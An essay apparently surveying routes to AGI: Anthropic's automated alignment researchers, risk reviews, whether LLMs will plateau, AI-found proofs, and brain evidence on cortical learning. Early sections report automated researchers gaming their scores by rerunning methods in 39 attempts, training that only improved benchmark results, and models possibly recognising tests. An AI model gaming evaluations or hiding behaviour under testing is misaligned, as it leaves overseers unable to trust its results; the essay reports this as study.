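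The human figures come from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The people could not test their ideas and improve them based on the results, whereas the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The check that training had not damaged the models' general abilities was also loose. The models passed in all ten cases even though they got worse at following precise instructions in every one, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them.

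In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received only a little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the unfinished model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next.

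All of this depended on having a score to improve. People had already identified and defined each of the ten failures and built a test for it. A failure that appears only in a more capable system, or only after days of work on a real task, would give the automated researchers no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a cheating attempt, but they note that these models did little to avoid detection.

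*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AIs could do damage in this role even if they don't want to deceive anyone. It considers a research programme that ends in an overall judgement of how safe the next AI is. If the AIs doing the research make mistakes that people can't spot, the programme's human overseers could conclude that a badly misaligned system is safe. Benchmarks can protect against this, but there isn't one for judging whether a new kind of AI will be safe.

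### From this year's models to the next

AI companies now have to make such judgements about their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. This last claim rests partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models and partly on an assessment of the current ones. The report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

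In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also thought, from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

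The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though the reviewers say the company's comments changed none of their conclusions. Even so, their reason for agreeing, the model's limited capability, matters more than the agreement itself. Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe this year, but that reason gets weaker with every improvement and will be no use for an AGI. A company that wants to reason from today's models to an AGI has to rely on its evidence about alignment, which METR found inadequate.

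Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can rarely tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. The near-copies in *Teaching Claude Why* are a small, documented case of training that taught a model to do well on a benchmark. The researchers found the problem only because they had kept a separate audit for comparison.

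### Will LLMs reach a plateau?

Better tests would help with these problems, but they would not help much if AGI turned out to be a different kind of machine, as Byrnes expects. He thinks LLMs will level off short of AGI and that the main thing they lack is true *continual learning*, which is lasting learning that happens while a system is in use.

His example of founding a company and running it for years shows why he cares about this. Founders begin with little idea of what their customers want or which suppliers are reliable. They learn it on the job, and what they learn in the first year helps them understand what happens in the second. The makers of an LLM normally fix its internal numbers before they release it. Anything it learns at work has to stay in its *context window*, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, or go into notes it can read later. Notes work well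 for remembering facts, such as a supplier's phone number, but poorly for acquiring skills, such as driving. A model that works for years on something new would need many skills and ideas that were not in its training.

Developers could train the model further on its own experience, and they have strong commercial reasons to try. They would have to decide which experiences to make permanent and add them without damaging what the model has already learned. If they could do this with current methods, Byrnes's main objection would no longer apply. If it required a new kind of learning algorithm, the result might be closer to what he calls brain-like AGI than to an LLM.

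Seth Herd, a computational neuroscientist who moved into alignment research, expects developers to extend LLMs rather than replace them. He argued in 2023 that an LLM could form the core of a larger system that also had a memory for particular events and *executive functions*, the abilities people use to hold on to a goal, direct their attention and notice when a plan is failing. The automated researchers at Anthropic were a modest version of this. Each started every round with no memory of the last and relied on a file that recorded what it had tried and how well it had worked. They also shared their results on a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the team closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Herd would expect this drop, but it is weak evidence because they ran each version only once. Written memory let the team build on its own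 work for two days, but whether it could do so for two years is disputed.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets, whereas Byrnes thinks the brain has important tricks that engineers have yet to find. If Millidge is right, LLMs and brain-like AGI are more alike than their names suggest, and we should be able to learn a good deal about both from experiments on LLMs. We would still learn less about motives, because a network can learn about the world the way the cortex does without getting its goals the way a person does.

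AGI may be close even if LLMs level off. The title of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is a warning to people who find the idea of a plateau reassuring, and recent history supports it. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Another idea of that importance could spread faster, because far more researchers, money and computing power are now available to develop it. Byrnes doesn't find a plateau reassuring either, since his forecast allows for superintelligent brain-like AGI in as little as five years.

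### The wave of mathematical proofs

LLMs were still improving quickly at the end of 2026, most visibly in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the results, 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal in mathematics at this level. A typical result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT's paying customers use. A paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, took much more. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros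 have a real part of exactly 1/2, but until then nobody had proved any fixed upper bound below 1.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis itself with the help of the company's internal models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, where one lucky find can settle a question, made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the figures don't support the suspicion that AI is good mainly at searching for them.

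These proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can only repeat what people have already written, because nobody had written them. Byrnes's position is more careful, since he accepts that reinforcement learning can turn a model that rarely finds a proof into one that often does. He could also argue that the models are combining techniques from the literature, and this has some merit. The zeta paper proves a new *sieve*, a kind of tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more impressed and writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Much human mathematics also consists of combining known methods in new ways. If LLMs do plateau, they will already be better than most research mathematicians at finding proofs, which is a higher level than most people who predicted a plateau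 would have guessed.

Mathematics is a poor test of continual learning, though. A problem fits on a page, the background is in the published literature, and a computer can often check the answer, so the model doesn't need to remember what went wrong days earlier. The proofs therefore barely affect Byrnes's main argument, and they support Millidge only to the extent that finding proofs uses the same abilities as the rest of human thought.

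A fair test of that argument would be to give a model the same job for several months, have a colleague correct it, and see whether it improved as fast as a person does. If it did, with its internal numbers fixed and only notes to help it, Byrnes would lose his best argument. If it kept making the mistakes it made in the first week, Herd would have to explain why the added memory had not helped.

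### Comparing LLMs with recordings of the brain

Millidge's claim about the cortex seems to invite a more direct test, in which researchers look inside an LLM and inside a brain and see how much they have in common. Several groups have done this for language. They record people's brain activity while the people read or listen to sentences, and feed the same sentences to an LLM. For each sentence, the LLM's internal activity is a long list of numbers, x. The researchers then fit a simple formula to predict the brain recording y from it:

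y ≈ Wx + b

The researchers choose the numbers W and b to give the best fit on some of the sentences, then test the formula on the remaining ones. The more closely its predictions correlate with the recordings, the more similar they judge the LLM and the brain to be.

In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used this method to follow LLMs through their training. They examined models of eight sizes at 34 points, from before training to after 300 billion tokens. The match with the brain's language areas rose along with the models' grasp of grammar and other formal rules of language. It was less closely related to their knowledge of the world and ability to reason, which kept improving throughout training. Bigger models supply more numbers from which to predict brain activity. After correcting for this, the researchers found that bigger models were not reliably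 more brain-like. Once models had become better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer went with a closer match.

So LLMs and the brain's language areas represent sentences in partly similar ways, and the similarity is not just a by-product of size. But it is limited to one part of what people do with language. The language areas are a small part of the cortex, and a match there is little evidence of how people plan a project or work out why a machine has broken down, the abilities Byrnes thinks LLMs lack.

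The comparison is even less informative about learning algorithms. It compares one trained model with another, and different algorithms can produce similar models by learning about the same thing. If two companies use different methods to train coffee robots in the same office, both robots will probably end up with something like a map of the office, and the maps will agree because the walls and doors are the same. Similarly, an LLM and a person who both learn English have to handle the same grammar. Untrained networks, whose numbers are random, also predict brain activity to some extent, so part of the match does not depend on learning at all.

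There are obvious signs that the algorithms differ. An LLM trains on far more words than a person hears in a lifetime and usually stops learning when its makers release it, while a person keeps learning. The two could still share a principle, such as learning by predicting what comes next, but a match between an LLM's internal activity and brain recordings can't establish that. To establish it, researchers would have to compare the two systems while they learn, and find out how much a single experience changes each one, what it retains a month later and what has changed inside it. Engineers can answer these questions for an LLM because they wrote its learning algorithm, but for the brain, researchers first have to work out how the cortex learns.

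## Is the cortex one general learning algorithm?

Different areas of the cortex handle sight, speech and planning. If each area works in its own way, researchers would have to copy them one by one. Studying the brain looks most promising if a single, fairly simple learning rule underlies them all, because researchers would then need to copy only that rule, and doing so might produce something as flexible as a person. That possibility depends on two separate claims: that the cortex is uniform, and that it learns from scratch.

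Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in 1978 that every part of the neocortex processes its inputs in much the same way. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his view that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and he thought the sensory cortex was not intrinsically sensory either. On this view, the visual cortex is visual because its signals come from the eyes. Mountcastle distinguished his proposal from Karl Lashley's older idea that one part of the cortex can take over the function of another. He called what the regions share a "processing function", and the engineer and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins later called it an "algorithm".

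In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A blank flash drive and the coffee robot with its random numbers start out the same way. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch: the cortex, the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back.

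Genes supply the cortex's learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so he does not mean that the cortex is a blank slate. Nor does he mean that everything comes from the outside world. For example, a young bird might hatch with a circuit that recognises good song but without any ability to sing. It could then learn by trial and error to produce song that the circuit recognises as good, and we would be right to call that song innate.

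Either claim, uniformity or learning from scratch, could be true without the other. Byrnes points out that the cortex could run 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still learn from scratch. He sees no way to make sense of a uniform cortex that doesn't learn from scratch, because learning would explain how similar tissue ends up doing such different jobs. But genes could give each area of a uniform cortex its own partly useful starting connections, which some researchers call *evolutionary pretraining*. Similarly, two coffee robots can run the same learning algorithm even if one starts with random numbers and the other with numbers copied from a robot that has already worked in a similar office. Evidence for uniformity therefore doesn't settle whether the cortex starts out useless.

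### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

One way to test Mountcastle's idea is to send an area of cortex input it doesn't normally receive and see how the area develops. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with ferrets, whose brains are still very immature at birth. Sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain with separate stations for sight and hearing. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes operations on ferrets one day after birth. The researchers cut off the hearing station's normal input and removed one of the usual targets of fibres from the eye. Those fibres then grew into the hearing station, which relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex along its existing connections.

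When the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them striped patterns at different angles and imaged the auditory cortex of four of them. In a normal visual cortex, most cells respond best to edges at one angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together. The rewired auditory cortex had the same organisation, and its cells were as selective as those in the visual cortex. But its layout was cruder, with 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which the preferred angle rotates) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in the visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes.

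The connections within the cortex had also changed, although the surgeons had not touched them. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot in the rewired auditory cortex, it labelled about 12 patches of connected cells, the same as in the visual cortex, compared with about 4 in a normal auditory cortex. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, from the same line of work, had already reported a larger-scale change. The auditory cortex normally arranges sounds along one dimension, from low to high pitch, but in rewired ferrets it held a two-dimensional map of what the eyes saw.

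In a companion experiment, the researchers trained ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as if they had seen it. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than normal ferrets can. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to such lights. MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn* reports Sur's view that the environment has an enormous effect but does not "write on a blank slate".

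In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept the results but think people have read too much into them. Noticing a light is a simple task, so the ferrets' success does not show that they used the new map of angles. The auditory and visual cortex also have similar basic circuits, so the auditory cortex may only have applied its usual processing to new input. Nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure, would have done the same.

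Makin and Krakauer use this to argue against the idea that any piece of cortex can learn any job. But if the auditory cortex can handle visual input because it already does much the same thing as the visual cortex, then Mountcastle was right about those two areas. The ferret experiments are good evidence that the primary sensory areas are alike, but they provide no such evidence about the frontal areas, which people rely on for planning and which a builder of AGI would particularly want to copy.

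### Blind people and deaf cats

Blindness from birth is a natural version of the experiment, because the visual cortex gets no signals from the eyes. Brain scans show that blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. In one study, researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses through the skull, and the readers made twice as many errors as when the pulses were fired into the air.

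Makin and Krakauer give several reasons to doubt that the sense of touch had taken over unused visual cortex. The pulses disrupted reading more there than over the area that handles touch and movement for the reading hand, which would be odd if visual cortex were only helping. The effects of such pulses also spread beyond their target. Later studies found the extra activity mostly in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people. These areas also keep their specialities. For example, an area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to bodies they feel.

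Experiments on deaf cats gave more precise results, because researchers could switch off small patches of cortex by cooling them. Some deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. Cooling a higher auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds removed this advantage, while cooling the primary auditory area made no significant difference. The higher area was apparently still locating things, but by sight instead of sound. Makin and Krakauer conclude that experience can strengthen what an area already does but can't give it a new function, even early in life. In 2025, Makin and other researchers published brain scans of three people before and after they had an arm amputated. The brain's map of the missing hand had barely changed.

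This evidence counts against the popular idea that one sense can simply take over another's part of the cortex, but it counts less against Byrnes's position. In his account, genes fix the long-range wiring, so an area that gets no touch signals cannot learn about touch. An area that has spent years learning one task may also be slow to learn another.

Restored sight is harder for Byrnes to explain. Some children born with dense cataracts had them removed as late as age 12 and could see something straight away. They were even subject to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. A visual cortex that had received no input to learn from should not produce that illusion. The children may have had a little sight before surgery, though, since some light can get through a cataract. Makin and Krakauer respond to this possibility with a study of fish that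 developed working visual circuits even without neural activity. But fish have no neocortex and do much of their visual processing in the midbrain, which Byrnes already regards as innate.

### Cell types in the mouse brain

Other evidence comes from the types of cells that make up the cortex. In 2023, several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in millions of individual cells, used those measurements to sort the cells into types, and mapped each type's location. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews the results.

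Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have a great variety of cell types, since it does the most sophisticated work. Richard Masland, who had spent years classifying the cells of the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. The atlases list thousands of types across the brain, but the greatest variety is in deep structures such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. Areas of the cortex consist largely of the same types, with modest local differences.

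Chen and Macosko explain this with Byrnes's division between a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. A learning system can grow by adding more of the same parts, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code, but an innate reflex such as swallowing needs specialised parts. Growth by adding more of the same parts could also explain how the human cortex expanded so quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

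The atlases make uniformity more plausible, but they don't establish it. A memory chip and a processor both consist mainly of transistors, and they do different things because of how the transistors connect. Two areas of the cortex could similarly have different circuits made from the same types of cells. The atlases also provide little evidence about whether the cortex learns from scratch, since a list of cell types does not show whether the connections between them are useful at birth.

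### How much fits in a genome

A common argument for learning from scratch is that the genome is too small to describe a working brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other:

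100 trillion synapses ÷ 6.2 billion bits ≈ 16,000 synapses per bit

The genome would have to be 16,000 times as large to record even whether each synapse should be strong or weak. It is also too small to hold a separate entry for each neuron in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the number of these neurons at 16 billion, which leaves less than half a bit for each, and the genome must also contain the instructions for the rest of the body.

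So although genes cannot set each synapse separately, they can set a great many with one rule. A few lines of code can print a multiplication table with a trillion entries, because the entries follow a pattern. Similarly, a rule such as "connect cells that lie close together and prefer similar angles" could shape billions of synapses while taking up very little of the genome. One per cent of the genome could hold about as much information as 2,500 pages of text, which is room for a good deal of innate knowledge.

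Anthony Zador, Alexei Koulakov and their colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (CSHL) in New York tested this idea on artificial neural networks. They compressed the information needed to build a network, as a genome might. According to CSHL, without any training the resulting networks recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems and played the video game Space Invaders reasonably well. The size of the human genome is therefore no reason to rule out compressed skills of this kind, though the experiment does not show that the genome contains them.

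Byrnes has a better argument, based on randomness. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many different ways. He thinks each cell combines a random selection of the signals near it. Researchers have found that comparable cells have different connections even in genetically identical fruit flies. If granule cells are connected at random, a neuron that receives their signals has to learn what each cell's signal indicates, because this differs between animals and genes could not specify it, however much information they could hold.

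This argument is persuasive for the cerebellum. Many areas of the cortex also have granule cells, but a commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that the argument applied there. Neighbouring cells in the cortex's input layer tend to respond to similar things, so it matters less which of them a neuron connects to. The commenter also noted that when researchers sewed animals' eyelids shut so that they never saw anything, neurons in their visual cortex still responded most strongly to edges at particular angles.

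Byrnes suggests that the cortex could start learning before the eyes open, by treating the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the developing retina as if they were images. That may be right, but it makes his hypothesis hard to test, since he can attribute a skill that is present at birth either to the brainstem or to learning in the womb. Experiments that block the activity are more informative. Sharma and colleagues cite some in which blocking it weakened cortical cells' preference for lines at particular angles. But those experiments began late in development, so they show that cells need activity to keep the preference, but not whether they need it to acquire one.

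### The case for innate structure

Many psychologists think the cortex contains machinery that evolved for particular tasks. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, and Steven Pinker defends a similar view in *The Blank Slate*. They argue that some problems are too hard for a general learner. For example, nobody could discover the genetic harm from incest by trial and error, because it appears only in the next generation. They also expect natural selection to favour animals that are born with some of the knowledge they need.

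Byrnes agrees that people have many innate drives, but he places them in the hypothalamus and brainstem and thinks the cortex learns how to satisfy them. An innate aversion to incest would fit this arrangement. Some developmental psychologists think infants also have an innate understanding of the world, which would be harder to fit in. Elizabeth Spelke calls this understanding *core knowledge* and includes a basic grasp of objects, other people, numbers and places. Babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, which suggests that they expected it to stop.

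Byrnes asks three questions about any such result. First, is it real? Respected books report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Second, could the baby have learned the behaviour? A three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds. Third, could the brainstem produce it, using its own visual and motor circuits? Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. These sensible questions mostly show that the evidence for innate knowledge is inconclusive, not that babies learn about solid objects from scratch.

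Zador thinks that animals owe most of their abilities to innate wiring. He accepts that people spend far longer learning than other animals do, but CSHL quotes him as saying that we learn language so easily because the necessary circuits are "primed and ready". Byrnes objects that Zador's 2019 paper on the subject treats the brain as a single thing and doesn't consider that the cortex and brainstem might differ greatly in how much they learn.

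Other critics deny that the cortex is uniform. Early studies counted about the same number of neurons, 80 to 120, beneath each tiny patch of cortex in several areas and species, which suggested a standard building block. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* reports that later work has not supported this. In monkeys, for example, the neurons' signal-receiving branches are smaller and simpler in the primary visual cortex than in areas further along the visual pathway. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* adds that in primates, neurons are most densely packed at the back of the cortex and least densely at the front.

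Byrnes compares these differences to settings, which engineers can vary from one part of a neural network to another while using the same learning algorithm throughout. He also points out that the six-layered neocortex changes gradually into older kinds of cortex with only three layers. A program that sorts lists can't change by small steps into one that solves logic puzzles while staying useful at every step, so he takes the gradual change in the cortex as a sign of one algorithm with different settings. This is a reasonable reading, but if every difference between areas counts as a setting, no discovery could prove him wrong. His more testable claim is that a researcher who thoroughly understood one area would be "well on their way" to understanding any other.

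In *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argue that decades of searching for one standard cortical circuit have produced no agreement on what it does, or even on whether it exists. They suggest that the cortex may instead combine many elementary operations, such as holding something in memory, directing information from one place to another and choosing between options. They compare it to a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip with a regular grid of components that engineers can configure to perform different operations in different places.

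The comparison is a problem for Byrnes because such a chip also looks uniform. If Marcus and his colleagues are right, we should still expect the same cell types everywhere, as the mouse atlases found, and areas could still change gradually from one to the next. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to compare how different areas learn. For instance, they could record synapses in a sensory area and a frontal area while an animal learns, and check whether one rule predicts the changes in both.

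### What each answer would mean for copying the cortex

The evidence is stronger for uniformity, at least among sensory areas, than for learning from scratch. If both claims are true, someone trying to copy the algorithm can study whichever area is easiest to work with. As *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) notes, a finding about one module would then apply to the whole cortex. Engineers would still need to know how to connect the areas (one map distinguishes 180), but Byrnes suggests they could take much of this from published neuroscience. He also expects the learning rule to be simple, because people use it to learn subjects evolution never prepared them for, such as quantum mechanics, and only very general principles would work for those.

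It is less clear how much of the wiring between areas a copy would need. Byrnes thinks some of it is dispensable, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage and some adults live independently without a cerebellum. But Makin and Krakauer report that most infants who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. When language does recover after damage to the left side of the brain, it relies on matching areas on the right that normally help with language. Engineers who simplified the wiring might therefore lose abilities they wanted.

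A cortex that learned from scratch but used many different learning rules would take longer to copy. Understanding the visual cortex might not help much with the frontal areas, which are harder to study in animals because it is harder to tell what their cells respond to. Engineers would have to work out which rules mattered for general intelligence, and a copy that lacked one might plan badly even if it could see well.

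If the cortex uses one rule but starts with useful connections, a copy of the rule alone would start with less knowledge than a newborn has. More training could make up for this, because engineers can give a machine far more experience than any child gets. The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes later agreed with this view, writing that what evolution put into the cortex was probably not strictly necessary. The main risk is that a learner without this head start would take impractically long to learn anything else. Engineers might then have to supply a substitute, as they did for image recognition when they designed networks that detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture.

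Copying the brain would be least promising as a route to AGI if the cortex used many different learning rules and also depended on innate content. Researchers would then have to work out each area's circuit along with whatever genes had built into it, and would probably do better to look for another route. Byrnes considers this unlikely, but he thinks understanding the parts of the brain that learn could take anywhere from five years to a hundred.

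## What attempts to reverse-engineer the cortex have produced

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes accepts that the brain is complicated but disputes the common view that brain-like AGI is therefore centuries away. He thinks engineers who only want to build an AGI can skip most of the research needed to explain everything a nervous system does. He doubts that anyone will complete such an explanation in the foreseeable future, even for the simplest worm. Biologists published the wiring of one worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they were still arguing about how parts of it worked.

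### Copying without understanding

Engineers need only the cortex's learning algorithm, because a machine that runs it can produce its own trained model. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes compares the cortex with artificial networks that recognise images. OpenAI has published pictures of the bewildering variety of things that individual units in such networks respond to. All of that variety came from *gradient descent*, a fairly simple procedure that repeatedly adjusts each number in the network slightly to reduce the error. Similarly, a psychologist could spend a career studying how adults tell one speech sound from another, but engineers wouldn't need the answer if they knew how the cortex learns to do it.

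Attempts to reverse-engineer the cortex can ignore much of the biology, because a program doesn't have to feed itself, grow or repair damage as a neuron does. Today's neural networks are an extreme case. Their units descend from a model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls that model "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. The networks work anyway, so a poor model of a neuron can be good enough for some purposes. It may not be good enough for copying the cortex, where chemistry that seems only to maintain the cell could turn out to be part of the learning rule.

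An AGI also doesn't need some parts of the brain, such as the circuits for smelling and breathing. The neocortex depends on deeper structures such as the thalamus, so Jeff Hawkins goes too far in dismissing everything outside it as "old brain" that engineers need not understand. Byrnes also thinks a machine would need a replacement for the brainstem and hypothalamus to supply its rewards. He therefore divides the job into understanding the parts that learn, understanding enough of the rest, and building the system, which includes writing fast code, training it and fixing whatever goes wrong. Most attempts so far have concentrated on understanding the parts that learn.

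Nobody has yet found the cortex's learning rule, as Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), and this is a reason to doubt that the rule is so simple. He writes that there are dozens of theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do, and that they all disagree. Some come with simulations, which he dismisses as "unimpressive toy models". By his test, a correct and complete theory would let somebody write a program that sees, talks, controls a body and invents new science. No theory comes close to passing, but a few have led to programs that do a recognisable part of the cortex's job.

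### Predictive coding

In *predictive coding*, each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it, and the area below sends back only the errors. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built the best-known model of this in 1999, in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex*. Suppose that I is the brightness of a spot in an image. An area of cortex holds an estimate, r, of what is causing it, and a connection of strength U converts that estimate into a predicted brightness, Ur. Meanwhile the next area up sends down its own prediction of r, written here as r_top. With a single input, and without the terms that give more weight to reliable signals, the model comes down to three equations:

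e = I − Ur

r ← r + k(Ue + r_top − r)

U ← U + ηer

The first equation gives the error, the second corrects the estimate, and the third changes the connection, which is how the model learns. The small numbers k and η set how fast the estimate and the connection change. If the brightness is 10, the estimate is 3 and the connection is 2, the prediction is 6 and the error is 4. If the area above predicts that r will be 4, and k is 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × (8 + 4 − 3), or 0.9, to 3.9. The prediction is now 7.8 and the error has fallen to 2.2. In the full model, the connection doesn't change much until the estimate has settled. With η at 0.01, a learning step at this point would raise U from 2 to about 2.09, so the first guess will be a little better next time.

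Rao and Ballard trained a network of this kind on photographs of natural scenes. The units that signaled errors came to behave like certain neurons in the visual cortex, which respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to one that extends beyond the small region they cover. Edges in natural scenes usually continue past a region that small, so the network predicted long bars well and short ones badly. When Rao and Ballard removed the feedback from the upper area, the units responded strongly to long bars too. This offers an explanation for a puzzling fact about real neurons and suggests a function for the cortex's feedback connections, which Byrnes (2020), in *My computational framework for the brain*, says outnumber the forward connections by about ten to one.

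Predictive coding may also help explain how the cortex adjusts many layers of connections, a problem for any theory of cortical learning. Artificial networks with many layers learn by *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each connection contributed to it. Real neurons can't do this in the standard way, because synapses carry signals in one direction and the error would have to travel back through separate connections whose strengths exactly matched the forward ones. Byrnes points out that neurons could easily adjust a single layer of connections from an error signal. Adjusting several layers is harder, and researchers have proposed many ways neurons might do it.

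In Rao and Ballard's scheme, each connection changes according to an error and an activity level at its two ends. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that a network with such local rules can make nearly the same changes as backpropagation. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley extended the result in 2020 to many of the network designs engineers use.

If the cortex works this way, Millidge's view that machine learning has already found many of its secrets is more plausible, but engineers have less to gain by copying the cortex. Predictive-coding networks also usually train more slowly on ordinary chips than networks that use backpropagation directly, because they have to settle on an answer for each example before learning from it.

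Byrnes thinks the cortex does make predictions of this sort, but through a different algorithm. In his 2020 sketch, the cortex holds many small models, and each predicts that certain inputs, or certain other models, will be on or off. Models can combine, so those for "purple" and "jar" can form a model for a purple jar. A model gains influence when its predictions come true or when it predicts a large reward. Favoring models that predict reward lets the same process make plans as well as form beliefs. Byrnes notes that it would also produce wishful thinking, which people do have. He has since corrected or retracted parts of the sketch, and it was never detailed enough to run as a program.

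### The Thousand Brains theory

Rao and Ballard's network learned from still photographs, but a child learns about a cup by turning it over and running a finger round the rim. Hawkins built his theory around this kind of movement. He thinks the neocortex consists of many similar *columns*, each of which receives signals from one small patch of skin or retina and learns a model of a whole object as that patch moves over it. The column stores these signals in a *reference frame*, a set of coordinates fixed to the object, so a cup's handle stays in the same place in the frame wherever the cup is in the room.

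Hawkins and his colleagues have also proposed which cells do this. Some neurons near the hippocampus, called grid cells, track an animal's position as it walks. They suggest that similar cells in the sixth layer of each column track the position of a fingertip on a cup, and that the fourth layer combines that position with what the finger feels there. Hawkins believes that people use reference frames to think about everything, including mathematics and society.

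Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle, is a program based on the theory. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, call it a "simple, first-generation implementation". Its version of a column is a *learning module* attached to a sensor that sees a small patch. As Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, describe it, the module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one specifies an object, the object's rotation R, the sensor's location x on the object, and a score e. When the sensor moves by an amount v, the module updates every hypothesis that is still in contention:

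x ← x + R⁻¹v

e ← e + (how well the new sensation matches the stored model at x)

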